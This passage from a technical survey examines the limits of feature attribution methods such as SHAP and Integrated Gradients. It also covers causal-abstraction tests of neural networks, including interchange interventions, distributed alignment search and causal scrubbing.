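Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attribution scores for an input x and chooses between two hypotheses about how the model's output behaves as feature j varies within δ of its value in x. For the watermark, the null hypothesis might be that the output stays constant, and the alternative that it changes noticeably. A test is any rule that turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

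A test's true negative rate is its worst-case probability of keeping the null hypothesis, over all models that fit that hypothesis. Its true positive rate is its worst-case probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, over all models that fit the alternative. A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability p gets rates of 1 − p and p, which sum to 1. According to the theorem, the two rates of any test based on a complete and linear method sum to at most 1, so no such test can be guaranteed to do better than ignoring the scores.

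Linearity in this theorem means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. The usual linearity axiom implies this when combined with completeness and dummy. Integrated Gradients has the property, and so does the version of SHAP that most software computes, which draws values for absent features without regard to the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP's conditional definition but didn't prove one.

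The theorem makes two assumptions. First, feature j must be able to vary continuously around its value in x, and part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line segments outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition for any piecewise linear behaviour. The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, and the scores are then a reliable guide.

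The proof starts with a model that depends on feature j alone. Under completeness and linearity, that feature's score is f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline. We can then choose any behaviour inside the neighbourhood of x and any number φ, and tilt a straight segment of the function outside the neighbourhood until the average output over the baseline equals f(x) − φ. This makes the score φ without changing the model's behaviour near x.

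In this way one can build two models, one satisfying each hypothesis, that have the same scores. The test then rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both models, so it is right with probability 1 − p for the model that satisfies the null hypothesis and p for the other. Taking the worst case over more models can only lower these rates.

Models with a single feature t are enough to illustrate the problem. Completeness alone fixes their scores, so every complete method agrees on them.

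| Model | Score at t = 1, baseline 0 | Effect of raising t slightly |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | Output rises |
| 3t − 2t² | 1 | Output falls |
| min(2t, 1) | 1 | No change |
| t² − t | 0 | Output rises |

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues gave a similar example earlier, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Their model is 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value of x is 2. That person might conclude that increasing x would raise the output further, but the output is already at its maximum.

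The plain gradient gives the right answer for all four models in the table because it depends only on how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can detect perfectly whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. The result holds if the models' gradients change at a bounded rate and the neighbourhood is small enough for that rate. They state it with a single neighbourhood size for every differentiable model, which can't be right because, for any fixed size, some model is flat at x and rises steeply a little further away.

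This is consistent with Taimeskhanov and Garreau's bound, which limits how far complete and linear methods can differ from gradient times distance on nearly linear models. For 3t − 2t², gradient times distance is −1 and the score is 1. The difference of 2 comes entirely from the function's curvature between the baseline and the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues also asked how often scores have the wrong sign in a class of models too simple for the theorem to cover. The models are axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and at least 2, and a follows a standard normal distribution. They proved that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the models when xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the baseline. For example, suppose that a = 1 and n = 2, and that x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75 over the baseline. The slope at x = 1 is 1, but the score is −0.75.

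The proof assumes that x averages 0 over the baseline, but the statement of the result omits this condition. Without it, the signs can disagree for fewer than 1% of the models. This happens when n = 2 and the baseline is the single point 0.95, because the score then reflects only what happens close to the input.

### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might not resemble these counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets (such as credit applications and the chemistry of wines) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the colour photos of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test inputs.

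Bilodeau and colleagues tested two tasks. In the recourse task, the user must decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the model's output. The test returns "raise" if the feature's score is above a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user must decide whether the model's output depends on a feature at all. The test returns "yes" if the absolute value of the score is above a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds for each task.

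To find the true answers, they ran each network on 20 copies of the input, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, they compared the average output when the feature was raised with the average when it was lowered. For spurious features, they counted the network as reacting to the feature if its output varied more than it did for 80% of 100 other sampled inputs.

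SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did somewhat worse when the baseline set all features to their average than when it set them to their minimum. On some of the tabular tasks, simpler methods did much better than guessing. These were plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input. On images, every method was close to chance.

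The tabular results are stronger evidence against relying on the axioms than the image results. Gradients succeeded on the tabular data, so the scores could have carried the information, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients lost it. On images, gradients failed too, even though they have neither a baseline nor completeness, so completeness and linearity can't explain the failures there. Bilodeau and colleagues also had to approximate SHAP on images by masking groups of pixels, so that part of the experiment doesn't test exact Shapley values.

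Querying the model directly works better for these tasks. One can test whether changing a feature by up to δ can raise the output by ε by running the model at n random points in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of test never reports an increase that doesn't exist, and that it misses a real one with probability (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ if the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For a ten-pixel watermark and L = 1, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which changing the pixel values by 5% changes the output by more than 1%.

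### Features that cannot change the prediction

Another line of work tests Shapley values against a definition of relevance from logic, using models small enough to write out in full. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines relevance using abductive explanations. An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing this guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

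*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. However, the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂.

The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. Learning x₁ first raises the average to 1, a gain of 1/4. Learning x₂ first raises it to 5/4, and learning x₁ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. The two effects of x₁ cancel, so its score is 0. Learning x₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 1/4, the average of the two. Using a fixed baseline of (0, 0) instead of the average over all inputs removes the cancellation but still ranks the features wrongly, with scores of 1/2 for x₁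 and 1 for x₂.

These scores break none of the axioms. Although x₂ is irrelevant to this prediction, Dummy doesn't apply to it because the model uses x₂ when x₁ = 0.

An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a model with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 exactly when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. The values of x₂, x₃ and x₄ guarantee this output whatever x₁ is, and x₁ is irrelevant. Yet x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0.17, while each of the others gets −0.12. The positive score reflects a real property of the model, since fixing x₁ at 0 doubles the share of inputs with output 1, from 3/16 to 3/8.

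Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, at least one input had an irrelevant feature with a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. In 12%, at least one input had a relevant feature with a score of zero. These problems are less common for a given prediction, because each function has 16 inputs and a single affected input is enough for the function to be counted. Across all inputs, the rates are about 10% and 4%, and an irrelevant feature had the single largest score for only about 0.2%.

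The counterexamples extend beyond four features and yes-or-no values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for every even number of features from four up, there is a function for which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument to other kinds of model. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model, whose output changes at a bounded rate, in which the feature that determines the output scores 0 and the other scores 1/2.

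In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate the objection that Shapley values and relevance simply measure different things. They reply by proving that a feature is relevant if and only if it takes part in some minimal adversarial example, meaning an altered input that changes the prediction. This makes relevance easier to grasp, but it isn't independent evidence, because it restates the definition in other terms. By a known duality, the features in abductive explanations are the same as those in the minimal sets of changes that can alter the prediction.

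The objection is therefore partly right. Relevance and Shapley values both accurately describe how the output depends on the input, but they measure different things. Relevance is also rather coarse, since a feature counts as relevant even if it matters only in combination with values that never occur in practice. But the counterexamples do refute the common inference that a feature with a larger score matters more to the prediction.

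### Changing the axioms or the scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to SHAP's choice of v(S), the model's average output when the features in S are known, rather than to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces the average with a rule modelled on measures of voting power: v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature's corrected score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the four-feature example, x₁ gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each.

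The corrected scores always sum to 1, so they no longer satisfy completeness. They are also never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. They don't help the loan applicant either, because the only feature in a nonconstant single-feature model always gets a corrected score of 1, so the scores still don't distinguish t from 3t − 2t².

Computing the scores is also hard, because checking that a set of features guarantees a prediction means ruling out every exception. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, searches for exceptions only in a sample of inputs, so the guarantee covers only that sample. They compared its five top-ranked features with SHAP's on eleven datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The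 choice of definition matters in practice, but this comparison doesn't show which ranking is more faithful.

A different repair would be to strengthen the dummy axiom to cover features that don't matter near the input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau report that simple versions of this idea contradict the other axioms. For example, the output of the model min(2t, 1) is flat at t = 1, so a local dummy axiom would require a score of 0, but completeness requires a score of 1.

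Taimeskhanov and Garreau's proposal keeps linearity and drops the other axioms. They define attributions for the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build other models by adding boxes. The attributions depend on how one scores a box. In their introductory version with two features, the score of x₁ is the model's average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies over its range. If a model depends on x₁ alone, the score is the model's output, so t and 3t − 2t² again get the same score at 1.

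Researchers also disagree about which axiom is at fault. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider linearity the one reasonable requirement, whereas Kumar and colleagues single it out for criticism. Shapley values are the unique solution only because of a linearity condition on the sum of two games, but Kumar and colleagues see little meaning in such a sum unless the model itself is a sum of separate effects.

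### Correlated features

Kumar and colleagues show that under SHAP's conditional definition, scores can depend on how many copies of the same information the input contains. Take the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and average zero. Each feature gets a score of 1/2. Now add a feature x₃ that always equals x₂. The feature x₁ gets the credit whenever it is added after at least one of the two copies, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Its score therefore rises to 2/3, and the copies get 1/6 each. The model's predictions on real data haven't changed, but x₁ now looks four times as important as x₂.

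Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If a protected characteristic has a perfect proxy in the data, two auditors could report different scores for the same model because only one counted the proxy as a separate feature.

Drawing absent features independently of the known ones avoids giving credit to an unused copy of a feature the model uses, but it creates impossible inputs. If x₃ always equals x₁x₂ in the data, changing x₃ alone produces a combination that never appeared in training. The scores then depend partly on the model's arbitrary behaviour on such inputs, which someone could manipulate to make a biased model look fair.

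Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a theorem about rankings of correlated features. They state that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, but these words have special meanings in their paper:

- Complete means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. It has nothing to do with scores that sum to a difference in output.
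- Stable means that the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model, and not that it stays the same when the input changes slightly.
- Faithful means that the ranking agrees with the model's own importance scores, such as the average size of its SHAP values over a dataset.

To prove this, suppose two features are so closely correlated that some good models score the first higher and others score the second higher. A stable ranking must be the same for all these models, and a complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. A ranking that is both stable and complete therefore contradicts the scores of some of the models.

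Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features play symmetric roles, retraining reverses their order half the time. In their lending example, a bank's stated reason for refusing a loan could switch between income and debt-to-income ratio, depending only on the random seed used in training.

But the theorem doesn't show that any single model's attribution is unfaithful, because it measures faithfulness against the attribution scores and so can't show whether those scores are right. If two models rely on different features, faithful explanations of them should differ. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. Their remedy is to average the scores of 25 or more models and report ties. The result describes what such models have in common, and may not match the model a bank uses.

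Caraker and colleagues also summarise Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is a mistake, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

### Worst cases and the purpose of attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee that scores will work for every model in a rich class, but leaves open whether they work for most models that people train. However, even a quadratic in one variable is enough for a counterexample, and the experiments on tabular data found the predicted failure in ordinary trained networks. The experiments covered small networks and two tasks, with 20 inputs per dataset. They are enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who uses SHAP or Integrated Gradients for those tasks, but not to estimate how often the methods fail elsewhere.

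A more basic reply is that attribution isn't meant for these tasks. Kumar and colleagues discuss a reading of Shapley values as contrastive explanations of why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. On this reading, a score of 1 is correct for both t and 3t − 2t², because moving t from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1 in both cases, and the score doesn't describe what would happen if t rose further.

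This reply is sound, but it is a large concession, because many people read scores as claims about the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A trial either uses a criterion or doesn't, so the theorem about continuous features doesn't strictly apply. But Létoffé and colleagues' two-feature example shows that a yes-or-no feature can have a Shapley value of zero and still determine the output.

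The contrastive question may also lack a useful answer. Kumar and colleagues note that there may be no possible input that produces the average output, so comparing a prediction with that average may mean little to the person affected. The way Shapley values divide credit among features can be uninformative too. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model f multiplies d independent features that each average zero, every feature's Shapley value is f(x)/d, even if one feature is far larger than the rest.

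Some criticisms of attribution are based on a misunderstanding of its purpose. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients assign non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity the model predicts. Suppose a sensor reading x₁ is a signal plus noise, and x₂ measures the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The model depends on x₂ even though x₂ is unrelated to the signal, so a non-zero score for x₂ is functionally faithful. The score misleads only someone who wants to learn about the data instead of the model.

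### What implementation invariance rules out

Attributions can still have a modest form of functional faithfulness if they are limited to contrastive questions. But even then, they can't describe how a network computes its output if they satisfy implementation invariance. This axiom requires two networks that compute the same function by different steps to get the same attributions, so the attributions must either leave out whatever distinguishes the two mechanisms or be wrong about at least one of them.

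For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) or as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (3, 1), the first network passes x₁ to the output and its ReLU unit stays at zero. The second passes x₂ to the output and uses its ReLU unit to add the difference of 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both networks a score of 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. These scores correctly describe how both networks' output depends on the inputs along the path from the baseline. They also happen to match the steps the first network takes, but they don't show that the second carries the value of x₂ to the output and then cancels it.

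*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* notes that Sundararajan and colleagues justified implementation invariance by defining attribution as assigning credit for the output to the input features. That definition doesn't mention internal steps, so the axiom's omission of them isn't an oversight.

Dropping implementation invariance would remove the obstacle but wouldn't make an explanation mechanistic, as the example of LRP showed. A mechanistic explanation has to specify which parts of the network do what.

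## How intervention tests compare a network with an algorithm

An explanation of what each part of a network does also implies what should happen if someone changes that part. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher believes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. If the researcher is right, changing the activations that represent S so that they represent 9 should change the output to 9 + c. Causal consistency means that a network and an algorithm agree when researchers make matching changes to both.

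### Exact transformations and constructive abstraction

The idea comes from general work on causality. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when two models of the same system, one more detailed than the other, agree about the effects of interventions. In their framework, a causal model is a set of variables, each determined by an equation. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value.

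Their example of a failure is cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which protects against heart disease. Two diets can raise the total equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart. A model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease therefore cannot correctly predict the effect of raising it, and early trials of such diets had contradictory results.

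If the two models do agree, Rubenstein and colleagues call the simpler one an exact transformation of the more detailed one. Their definition compares probability distributions. A network and an algorithm usually involve no randomness, so Pîslar and colleagues use a version that compares single runs:

τ(L(b, i)) = H(δ(b), ω(i))

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. L(b, i) is the full set of values in the network when it runs on input b under the intervention i. To translate from the network to the algorithm, δ maps inputs, ω maps interventions, and τ maps the values of all the variables. The equation must hold for every input and intervention under consideration. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then making it in the algorithm.

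Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this condition can be far too easy to meet. Any two models can meet it if neither allows changes and the background conditions are fixed so that only one state can occur in each. If τ maps every state of the first model to the one state that occurs in the second, the condition holds even if the models have nothing in common.

Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition by deriving ω from τ, instead of leaving it a free choice, and by requiring every intervention on the simpler model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. The strictest version, constructive abstraction, also sorts the detailed model's variables into separate groups. Each variable of the simpler model depends only on its own group, and an extra group can hold the remaining variables.

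For example, a detailed model of a referendum might have 99 voters in three social groups of 33, while a simpler model has only the number of yes votes in each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total, but setting one person's vote has no counterpart in the simpler model because it doesn't determine the group's total. In a network, the groups are sets of neurons.

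### Swapping activations between inputs

The theory doesn't specify which interventions to try on a network, and most arbitrary settings of its neurons would never occur in normal use. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) took the new values from a run on a different input, as in resample patching, and called this an interchange intervention. The researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm, which gives an exact prediction that ordinary patching doesn't provide.

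In the addition example, let the base input be (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input be (4, 5, 6). The algorithm takes S = 4 + 5 = 9 from the source and adds c = 3 from the base, which gives 12. In the network, the researcher patches the location that supposedly holds S with its activations from the source. The network passes if it outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the location does not affect the answer. An output of 15 would suggest that it already holds the sum of all three numbers.

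One swap is weak evidence that the location holds a + b. In this example, every number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so the output would also be 12 if the location held b + c or a + c. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the output would still be 12 if the location held a + b, but 15 if it held either of the other sums. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs, which means a million pairs if each number is a digit from 0 to 9.

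They also require the corresponding test for the location that holds c. If the two locations together carry everything that reaches the output, passing both tests on every pair shows that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. If information also reaches the output by other routes, the network could pass both tests and still fail when someone swaps in S and c at the same time, each from a different source.

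Interchange interventions improve on probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Swapping the activations at that location wouldn't change the output, which would show that the network doesn't use the information.

For most networks, researchers cannot test every pair of inputs, and few algorithms match a network perfectly. They therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

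This score needs a baseline, because a network that solves the task without using the chosen location still passes whenever the algorithm predicts no change. For random digits, a + b is the same in the source and the base about 7% of the time. But if the variable has two equally common values, such as ABAB and ABBA in the indirect-object task, half of random swaps leave it unchanged, so an unused location scores 50%.

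Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences containing words like "every", "no" and "not". They compared the networks with an algorithm that works out the relation between matching phrases and combines the results. A network based on BERT, an early Google language model, judged 88% of test pairs correctly and partly matched the algorithm in the swap tests. An LSTM, an older type of network, judged only 46% correctly and did not match the algorithm.

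### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread a variable across neurons that also hold other variables. Suppose a network adds a, b and c, and the algorithm first computes S = a + b. One neuron holds 2S + c, another holds S − 2c, and later layers recover the answer as (3 × the first − the second)/5. For the base (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 9 and −3, and for the source (4, 5, 6) they hold 24 and −3. Replacing the base's S with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12, but swapping the first neuron gives 15 and swapping the second gives 6. The swap works along a direction instead of a single neuron. When S rises by 1, the first neuron rises by 2 and the second by 1. Swapping only the component along that direction changes the neurons to 21 and 3, and the output is 12.

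*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for such directions by training. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of directions, k, that will stand for the variable.
2. Rotate the layer's coordinates, and treat k of the new axes as the candidate location.
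3. Run the network on a base and a source. Replace the base's values along those k axes with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to give the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After training on many pairs, freeze the rotation and measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

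If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations for the base and the source, and the columns of the matrix R are the k directions, step 3 replaces h_b with

h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

The term in brackets is the difference between the two inputs along the chosen directions. Components perpendicular to those directions keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching in a learned coordinate system, where some axes stand for the algorithm's variables and the rest for activity the algorithm leaves out. In the theory's terms, the algorithm is then a constructive abstraction of the rotated network, not of the original neurons.

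The choice of k matters, since more directions can carry more information. Researchers originally had to search for a suitable k by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that search with a mask learned along with the rotation.

Testing on new pairs guards against a rotation that works only on the training pairs, but the test isn't independent of training, because step 4 trains the map on the same kind of swap.

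### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a variable and check that the output changes as predicted. They can also make only changes that shouldn't matter if their hypothesis is right, and check that the network still works. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second method into a general test.

Causal scrubbing makes two kinds of replacement. If a location holds S = a + b, its activation for (1, 2, 3) should be interchangeable with its activation for (3, 0, 7), because S is 3 in both. If a component plays no part in the hypothesis, its activation can come from a random input. The method makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, in the same run. It works backwards from the output, so it also rebuilds the activation for S from parts, taking the influence of a from one input, the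 influence of b from another, and any influence of c from a random third input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the matching concept in the theory of causal models, an interchange intervention whose source values themselves come from runs with swaps.

This test requires only a statement of which inputs the location treats as equivalent, not a translation from values of S to activations. It produces one number for the whole hypothesis, the share of performance recovered. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0% means it does only as well as if the correct answers were shuffled.

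Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. According to the hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88% when the hypothesis specified how the two heads compute their check, 84% when it specified the third head's computation instead, and 72% when it specified both. Redwood also tested an explanation of induction heads, which continue repeated text by predicting B after A if "A B" appeared earlier. The simple textbook account recovered 35% of the performance on text where such copying often helps. Adding further pathways to the account raised the score to 86%.

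It isn't clear what these percentages mean. The scrubbed parenthesis checker that scored 72% had a loss (prediction error) of 1.22, higher than the 0.57 that a model would get by giving every string the same probability of being balanced. A team member later admitted being wrong about knowing how to interpret the scores. The results still helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability, according to a later comment by one of the researchers.

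*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a particular order. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the scrubbed loss rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong. But some false hypotheses also passed. Another program summed a list of numbers whose last entry was −1 or 1, then wrongly added 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignored the last entry, so scrubbing replaced that entry at random. The error fell from 2 to 0 in a quarter of cases, rose to 4 in another quarter and stayed at 2 in the rest. The average error was therefore still 2, and the hypothesis scored 100%.

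Checking each case separately would expose this cancellation. An interchange intervention would also expose the false hypothesis in a second example from the same post. The task there is to say whether two bits differ. The network returns the first bit, but the hypothesis says it returns the second. The network is right half the time with or without scrubbing, so the hypothesis passes the scrubbing test. But when the second bit of 00 is replaced with the second bit of 01, the hypothesis predicts that the output will change from 0 to 1, and it stays at 0.

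A vague hypothesis can also pass. If a single node stands for "sorts the list", the test can't reveal which sorting method the network uses. A comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that a hypothesis split into the steps of quicksort would fail on a network that uses mergesort. But detailed hypotheses take a lot of computation to test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that scrubbing follows each path through the network separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially.

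Redwood Research also acknowledged that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It may overrate an explanation that omits components that make the right answer less likely, because scrambling those components can improve performance.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Researchers have tested few published circuits this strictly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the networks themselves easier to explain by training small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when every other node was fixed at its average activation.

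These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

Even so, Gao and colleagues report that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". That standard requires activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. To test this, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. The circuits could still perform some tasks but not others. In some cases, two values were too few. One node, for example, had separate levels for code outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

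The other requirement is that nodes outside the circuit can take any value they normally have. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than a requirement that fixes those nodes at their averages, so Gao and colleagues used averages. They argue that unnatural averages should harm a circuit's performance far more often than help it, so they are unlikely to lead to an overestimate of that performance. They also showed that removing the circuit from the full model destroyed the model's performance on the task.

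This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't hold for components that work against the right answer. Fixing those components at their averages could improve performance, and removing the circuit wouldn't reveal that the explanation had left them out. Gao and colleagues themselves think full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing.

They also preferred averages to patching between paired prompts because patching gave less complete circuits, even though its scores were better. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that carries the name forward.

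The best evidence for one of the circuits came from a prediction about the unpruned model. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text to measure how deeply lists are nested. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. The unpruned model made both mistakes. This supports the mechanism independently of any patching score, but only for that circuit.

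### What perfect and partial scores establish

In practice, a perfect interchange intervention accuracy on every variable establishes only that, on the tested pairs and under the chosen alignment map, the network's output after each swap matched the algorithm's prediction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) interprets such a score more broadly, as agreement under all possible interventions. Other algorithms may also score perfectly on the same network. With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm can, sometimes even if the network's weights are random.

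A perfect score also doesn't show that the network has computed the variable at the chosen location. The location may hold a and b separately, before the network has added them, in which case the alignment map does the addition. The swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) then still gives 12, and every other swap also gives the predicted answer.

This happens in trained networks. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, then ran distributed alignment search with 256 directions at each layer. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the sum of all three numbers scored perfectly at every layer, including early layers where the separate numbers were still available and the network had apparently added nothing. The score shows only that 256 directions are enough to carry all the information about the inputs that affects the answer. Similarly, *Finding Alignments Between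 Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, but the directions for that variable could be decomposed into representations of the individual words.

Testing finer variables can help. If a researcher can swap *a* at a location without changing *b*, the location holds more than their sum. In GPT-2 small, *a* and *b* passed this test up to about layer 4, but by layer 11 only their sum did.

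Between those layers, every algorithm except the trivial one had a partial score. The algorithm that adds the first two numbers scored higher than those that add another pair first, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. A partial score could mean that the network follows the algorithm on some inputs and a different one on others, or that it does something that only resembles the algorithm.

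*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proves a result that helps with the second possibility. If an algorithm approximates a detailed model under a constructive map, it is an exact abstraction of another, similar detailed model. How similar the two models are depends on the chosen measure of distance. The algorithm is then a true account of a similar network, which may or may not be good enough for the network in use.

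Pîslar and colleagues pursued the first possibility by combining algorithms. Their combined model adds in one order for some inputs and in another order for others. Inputs that fit neither go to a model with no intermediate steps, which is trivially faithful because it does not describe the mechanism. They measure a hypothesis's strength by how many inputs it explains using intermediate steps. Assigning more inputs to the trivial model raises the interchange intervention accuracy but weakens the hypothesis.

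On the addition task and a second task in logic, combined models explained more inputs than single algorithms at every level of accuracy. This suggests some partial scores do come from networks that treat different inputs differently. An accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without the number of inputs it covers, since a researcher can reach 100% without explaining any inputs.

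## Theorems and counterexamples on causal consistency

A perfect interchange intervention accuracy depends on the alignment map as well as on the network. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task if the map is unrestricted. Other researchers have found false matches under much simpler maps, which makes the problem harder to fix.

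### The triviality theorem

The theorem covers invertible alignment maps that convert each layer's activations separately into new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinate. The map can be a rotation or any other invertible function, however irregular. The swapped values come from runs on real inputs, as in practice. The five assumptions are as follows.

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
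2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations make the later layers clearly prefer that answer.
4. The network is large enough to hold each of the algorithm's variables in a separate unit, in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

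A network that adds three digits, a, b and c, shows how weak a match can be. An absurd algorithm for the same task records whether a is odd, then checks the record against a. It outputs a + b + c if they agree and 0 if they don't. In a normal run they always agree, so the algorithm adds correctly. But if we copy the record from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the record is "even" while a is 1, so the algorithm outputs 0. No sensible network would work like this, yet the theorem guarantees a map under which our network matches the algorithm perfectly.

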